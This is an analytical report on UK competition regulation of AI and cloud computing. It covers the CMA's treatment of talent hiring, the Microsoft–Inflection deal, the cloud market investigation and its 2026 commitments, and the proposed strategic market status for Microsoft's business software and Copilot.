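Industry hired 65% of new AI PhDs in 2021, up from 41% in 2011, according to Stanford figures that the CMA cited. The CMA was told that universities could not match industry pay. Because "industry" includes start-ups, the figures don't show whether the largest companies were hiring a growing share.

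According to press reports, OpenAI offered researchers at Google packages worth $10 million, and Google responded with special grants of shares worth millions. When OpenAI's leadership was in doubt in November 2023, other companies quickly offered its staff jobs. Start-ups can rarely match such pay, but the offers also show that employers were competing hard for these people and could still recruit them from rivals. During its initial review, the CMA heard no concerns about non-compete clauses, which stop employees from joining a rival, or about restrictions on publishing research.

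OpenAI reportedly offered researchers more compute as well as more pay, and one organisation told the CMA that top engineers choose an employer for its resources, which makes expertise "a function of other inputs". Researchers need chips and data to test ideas for better training methods, and engineers can learn to run a very large cluster only where there is one. A developer that struggles to get compute will therefore struggle to hire too, even if nobody tries to keep staff from it. If this is right, better access to compute would also ease the talent shortage, while a rule about hiring alone would achieve little.

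Talent can also help a developer get compute, because a well-known team can attract the money to pay for it. When Mistral AI first raised money, it had little to show investors except its founders' experience. A developer with neither famous researchers nor a large cluster can't use one to get the other.

In the UK, training schemes are unlikely to change this soon. The government announced £118 million for AI skills, and Microsoft planned to train a million people. These programmes may help the many businesses that told the Office for National Statistics that a lack of expertise was delaying their use of AI, but they won't produce many people who can pre-train a frontier model.

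### Microsoft and the Inflection team

In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up with its own foundation models and a chatbot called Pi. They included two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and Suleyman took charge of Microsoft's new consumer AI division. Microsoft also obtained a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology but did not buy the company, which continued with a different business.

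The CMA investigated whether Microsoft's hiring of a team from Inflection amounted to a merger. UK merger law applies to "enterprises", and an enterprise can be just part of a business's activities. In September 2024, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had acquired one. Microsoft had taken on a team that already worked together, along with its know-how and the right to use the technology it had built. This allowed Microsoft to continue part of Inflection's work. A company that hires a single engineer also gains know-how, but it does not normally acquire a working part of the engineer's old business.

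The CMA then cleared the deal because Inflection was not a strong competitor. Its chatbot, Pi, drew only a small share of UK chatbot visits, and Inflection had not built up or kept its audience. The CMA also found that Inflection's foundation models put little competitive pressure on Microsoft. A company that hired the team behind a popular product could not rely on the same reasoning. The decision also makes it harder for a large company to avoid merger control by hiring a start-up's staff and licensing its technology instead of buying its shares.

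Large companies have continued to make such deals. Google rehired the founders of the chatbot company Character.AI in August 2024, and in July 2025 it hired the chief executive of the coding start-up Windsurf and some of his colleagues. It also licensed both companies' technology. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, the supplier of alignment data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. OpenAI then wound down its work with Scale, which it could do because other companies sold the same service.

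Researchers also leave the leading developers to found competitors. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab, which raised about $2 billion in 2025 before it had released a product. In January 2026 two of her co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI. Losing them hurts a young company more than their original departure hurt OpenAI.

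## What the cloud market investigation found about AI

When the CMA set out its concerns about compute in April 2024, it named its cloud market investigation as one of its responses. That investigation, into the companies that rent out compute, was already under way. It followed a study that Ofcom had begun on 6 October 2022, almost two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ofcom referred the market to the CMA on 5 October 2023. According to the timetable in the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*, an independent group chaired by Kip Meek published its provisional decision in January 2025 and its final decision on 31 July.

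### A different question

The foundation model review had examined whether a company that controls compute could harm the developers that need it. The cloud group mainly examined whether AI was changing competition between cloud providers. Its provisional decision, the CMA's *Cloud infrastructure services* (2025), considered whether conditions in accelerated compute, meaning cloud computing on AI accelerator chips, could affect the market for ordinary cloud computing, and whether demand for AI models might change how customers use several clouds. The summary of the final decision, the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), also described the subject as AI's "impact on cloud services".

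If AWS kept a start-up waiting for chips because the start-up competed with Anthropic, in which Amazon has invested, that would be the central harm in the foundation model review. In the cloud inquiry, it would matter mainly if it affected how AWS, Microsoft and Google compete for banks, retailers and hospitals, and one start-up's delay would hardly affect that competition.

Ofcom's referral covered the supply of cloud infrastructure, not foundation models, but it was probably still wide enough for the group to ask whether developers, as cloud customers, were getting chips on fair terms. The group collected some evidence on this, but the summary of its final decision includes no finding on it.

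### A concentrated market

UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020. Microsoft and AWS each had between 30% and 40% of infrastructure services, which are the raw processing, storage and networking. Google was third, with between 5% and 10%. The CMA found that Microsoft and AWS had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. It expected their position to last because a new provider must spend heavily on data centres before it can compete.

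Fewer than 1% of customers change provider each year. One reason is the egress fee, which a provider charges a customer for moving data out of its cloud. These fees affect smaller customers and those that store a lot of data the most. Technical differences also make switching harder, because an application written for one cloud may need rewriting for another, and a company's staff may know only one system. The group decided that competition was not currently harmed by discounts for customers that commit to a level of spending, or by the free credits that providers give to some customers, including AI start-ups.

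The group's finding on Microsoft's software comes closest to the kind of case the CMA had feared in AI. Microsoft licenses products such as Windows Server and the database SQL Server to AWS and Google, whose customers want to run them in the cloud. For some of these products, Microsoft charged AWS and Google more than it charged some of its own cloud customers at retail. It refused to supply AWS and Google with certain other products. The group compared wholesale prices with retail prices, estimated the rivals' profit margins and checked how much customers used the software on each cloud. It concluded that Microsoft's licensing practices made AWS and Google weaker competitors. The CMA has published no comparable analysis of whether a cloud provider disadvantages rival model developers when it supplies chips.

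The group decided that competition in cloud services was not working well. As an illustration, it calculated that if prices were 5% higher than in a well-functioning market, UK customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year. It did not estimate the actual overcharge.

### Why AI had changed little

On AI, the group concluded that it was "yet to materially alter" competition in cloud services.

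Its main reason was that accelerated compute is not a substitute for ordinary compute. A retailer that runs its website on ordinary processors would gain little by moving it to a cluster of AI accelerator chips, and ordinary processors are too slow for training a large model. A GPU rental specialist like CoreWeave therefore puts little competitive pressure on AWS's ordinary business, and it could not easily expand into that business because entry costs are so high.

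Accelerated compute also had few buyers, most of them model developers. Other customers rarely chose a cloud provider for its AI. Microsoft, AWS and Google's revenue from selling access to models was growing but was still a small part of their business. The group expected AI to become more important to customers and thought it could affect competition more in future, but did not predict when this would happen or which provider would gain.

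This reasoning fits the question the group asked, but the small number of buyers does not ease the concern in the foundation model review, because those buyers are the developers whose access to compute was in doubt.

### What the group learned about accelerated compute

The provisional decision, which contains more evidence on developers' access to chips than the summary of the final decision, lists 13 developers that bought accelerated compute from cloud providers. Eleven had used AWS, Microsoft or Google, and eight of the 13 had used two providers, though some of those eight had switched from one to the other. The list is illustrative and includes only developers that had found a supplier, so it can't show how many had failed to find one.

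Cloud providers were competing for these customers on price. One compared its rivals' discounts with its own and considered when to match them. Another wrote in internal documents that competitive deals had lowered the average price of its GPU capacity and that it expected further cuts by the end of 2025. Such price competition is hard to reconcile with a general refusal to supply. But the largest developers often got the biggest discounts, which do not help small developers waiting for capacity.

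Chips were also scarce for cloud providers. Even Microsoft was renting Nvidia GPUs from CoreWeave under a February 2023 agreement. One cloud provider told the CMA that Nvidia was helping CoreWeave and another specialist, Lambda Labs, by giving them preferential access to its chips. If so, a chipmaker can influence who can rent out compute. The group noted that both specialists still had far less capacity than the three largest providers, and provisionally concluded that the specialists' arrival had not strongly affected those providers.

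The group asked the providers how they divided their chips between their own models, their partners' models and other uses. An investigator would need these figures to tell whether a provider serves rival developers last. They would not be enough on their own, since a provider may give a partner more chips simply because the partner pays for more. The published text omits the percentages as confidential and says only that the split between the providers' own models and their partners' varied among the three companies.

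The group provisionally found that partnerships could harm competition if they restricted a developer from choosing other cloud providers. One provider had argued that partnerships helped competition by bringing AI to customers faster. Another warned that smaller providers might be unable to offer developers the compute they need. Both arguments are mostly about competition between cloud providers, and neither covers developers that have no partner.

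### The replies of Microsoft, AWS and Google

Microsoft objected to the treatment of AI more than to almost anything else. In its response to the provisional decision, Microsoft (2025) argued that accelerated and ordinary compute belong to one market. It wrote that customers buy them together, along with storage and networking, that providers house them in the same data centres, and that some tasks can move between the two types of chip. Microsoft said cloud companies would invest more than $250 billion in 2025, largely because of AI, and took this as proof that competition was working. The GW Competition & Innovation Lab's *The Regulation of the Cloud Market in the UK* similarly argues that the CMA overlooked a critical shift by leaving accelerated compute out of its analysis.

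Two products are not substitutes just because customers buy them together. A developer needs both storage and GPUs, and can't use more of one to make up for a lack of the other. Microsoft's point about moving tasks is better, but its example involved running a finished model rather than training one, and it conceded in a footnote that it was unclear how substitutable the two kinds of compute would be if chips were plentiful. Its argument is also awkward for Microsoft because, if there is only one market, model developers are buying in the same market that the CMA found to be concentrated and hard to enter.

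After the final decision, Microsoft said that the CMA had missed the mark, and AWS called the proposed intervention unwarranted, as ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’* reported. Google, which had complained about Microsoft's licensing, welcomed the CMA's finding on that licensing and asked for swift action. CISPE, a trade association of European cloud providers, was disappointed because it thought the CMA had treated the matter as a dispute between the largest companies. It also objected that Google would escape further scrutiny despite being much larger than any European provider (CISPE, 2025).

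### From a recommendation to voluntary commitments

The group recommended that the CMA's board prioritise investigating whether AWS and Microsoft should have strategic market status in cloud. It thought this was the only effective way to deal with all the problems it had found, because the CMA can adjust rules under its digital powers as the market changes.

On 25 March 2026, the board decided not to prioritise the two cloud investigations. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), published six days later, it would instead rely on voluntary commitments from AWS and Microsoft, review progress after six months, and open an SMS investigation into Microsoft's business software. The CMA's chair, Doug Gurr, who once ran Amazon's UK business, took no part in the decision, and the CMA did not say why.

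Most of the commitments make it cheaper or easier to move data between clouds:

| Subject | Microsoft | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Free data transfer for customers who switch | For 180 days, up from 60 | For 180 days, up from 90 |
| Data transfer for customers who use several clouds | At cost, now also on its premium network from UK data centres | At cost, with a free tier on its new direct links |
| Direct links to competitors' data centres | AWS by summer 2026, Google by early 2027 | Google first, then Microsoft in summer 2026 |
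| Competitors' requests for better technical connections | A new process within six months | An existing process |

Both companies also agreed to write the data transfer terms into UK customers' contracts. Customers can therefore hold them to these terms, but the CMA has no order to enforce. The companies were introducing AI agents to help customers move applications into the cloud, and the CMA expected such tools to eventually make switching between clouds easier.

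The commitments don't cover the price of AI accelerator chips, waiting times for them or how a provider allocates them. They do let a model developer move a large store of training data more cheaply to a cloud that has chips available, but free data transfer is of little use to a developer that can't find chips at any provider.

The board gave several reasons. It wanted the quickest and largest benefit for the UK, and AWS and Microsoft were already acting on data transfer and technical connections. It had seen no material progress on Microsoft's licensing, and it could address that licensing through the investigation into business software. Microsoft was also building AI into the programs that most British offices use, so the board thought it important to look at customers' choices early.

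The board also pointed to government policy. Ministers had told the CMA to use its digital powers flexibly and proportionately to support growth, and to help carry out their AI Opportunities Action Plan. In the board's summary of the policy, Britain could not "own the AI stack", least of all its most expensive layers, and should concentrate on areas such as AI applications. Because compute is one of those layers, the policy gave the board a reason to favour competition in software over competition in the inputs to models.

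### The critics' case

The law firm Macfarlanes called the decision a surprise and said in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* that people would ask whether the CMA was making too little use of its new powers. Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud provider Civo, said in ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction* that voluntary arrangements would have no real impact. Smaller providers like Civo have an interest in tighter rules for the market leaders, but the CMA also wrote that the commitments' effectiveness "remains to be seen".

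Microsoft itself had given the CMA a reason not to expect much from the new terms. In February 2025 it told the CMA that switching had not materially increased since the three largest providers dropped egress fees for switching customers a year earlier. *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* (Hogg and Bulla, 2026) likewise describes removing these fees as harmless but unproductive. The new terms are more generous, since Microsoft's customers can now leave a single service without paying, but the technical obstacles may matter more than the fees.

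The government's pressure for growth sharpened some of this criticism. In January 2025, the month of the provisional decision, ministers replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Gurr because they wanted more emphasis on growth. Microsoft cited the government's instructions in its response a few weeks later and proposed that the CMA monitor the cloud market before intervening, which is close to what the board chose to do. The board listed the government's steer among the factors in its decision, but this does not show that the steer was decisive. The board also went ahead with an investigation into business software, which Microsoft is unlikely to have wanted.

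Steptoe defended the decision in *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*, pointing out that cloud has no single monopoly supplier and is closely tied to the markets for chips and AI models, which complicates a forceful intervention in one of them. This is a reason to design a remedy carefully, but it could equally be a reason to examine cloud, chips and models together, which the CMA has not done since its foundation model review.

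### The assessment of October 2026

The CMA published its review of progress on 16 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud* that AWS and Microsoft had begun to connect their data centres directly to competitors' and had dropped fees for customers who move their data away. The CMA wanted both to do more to help customers manage logins and permissions across clouds and move systems between providers. It plans another update in spring 2027 and has not ruled out an SMS investigation into cloud.

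*Business software and cloud services* (2026) reports that on 19 November the CMA asked for evidence, due by 3 December, on how cloud developers manage access and use Kubernetes. Kubernetes is open-source software for running applications across many machines, and AI developers use it too. In its provisional decision, the CMA had warned that AI developers could become locked in when they use Kubernetes through a cloud provider's own managed system. The new evidence may therefore help developers that want to change supplier, though it doesn't cover whether they could get chips from the new one.

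The European Union may act on cloud sooner. It has been examining whether to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud "gatekeepers", a status that carries special obligations under EU law. In early December, Hale (2026) reported in *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* that both companies could be designated.

### Microsoft's business software and Copilot

The CMA opened its investigation into Microsoft's business software on 14 May 2026. On 16 October it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status for a group of products that includes Windows, Office, security tools, server software and databases. Microsoft would be the third company with the status, after Google and Apple. The consultation has closed, and the CMA must make its final decision by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026).

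If the CMA designates Microsoft, it wants to look at two subjects early. One is how Microsoft licenses its software to competing clouds, which the cloud group had found to be a problem. A remedy could help AWS and Google win business customers but would do little for model developers, who don't train models on Windows Server or SQL Server.

The other subject is Copilot, the AI assistant that Microsoft builds into its office programs. The CMA wants to check whether businesses can freely choose a different assistant. An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) told the CMA in June that many Microsoft licences include a version of Copilot at no extra charge. A competitor has to persuade these customers to pay for a second assistant, which may also need access to the documents and messages they keep in Microsoft's programs. Microsoft disagrees with the CMA and says all its products, including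 Copilot, are open and work with other products. Stanciuc reported that Microsoft also welcomed the CMA's finding that Microsoft's position in cloud did not justify designation.

The Copilot concern relates to how finished products reach users. It is similar to the CMA's fear in 2024 that companies already strong in business markets would steer customers' choice of AI services. A developer could have all the chips, data and engineers it needs and still lose customers to an assistant that comes with Office. If the CMA opens up distribution, successful developers will earn more and can spend more on compute, but no cloud provider will have to sell it to them.
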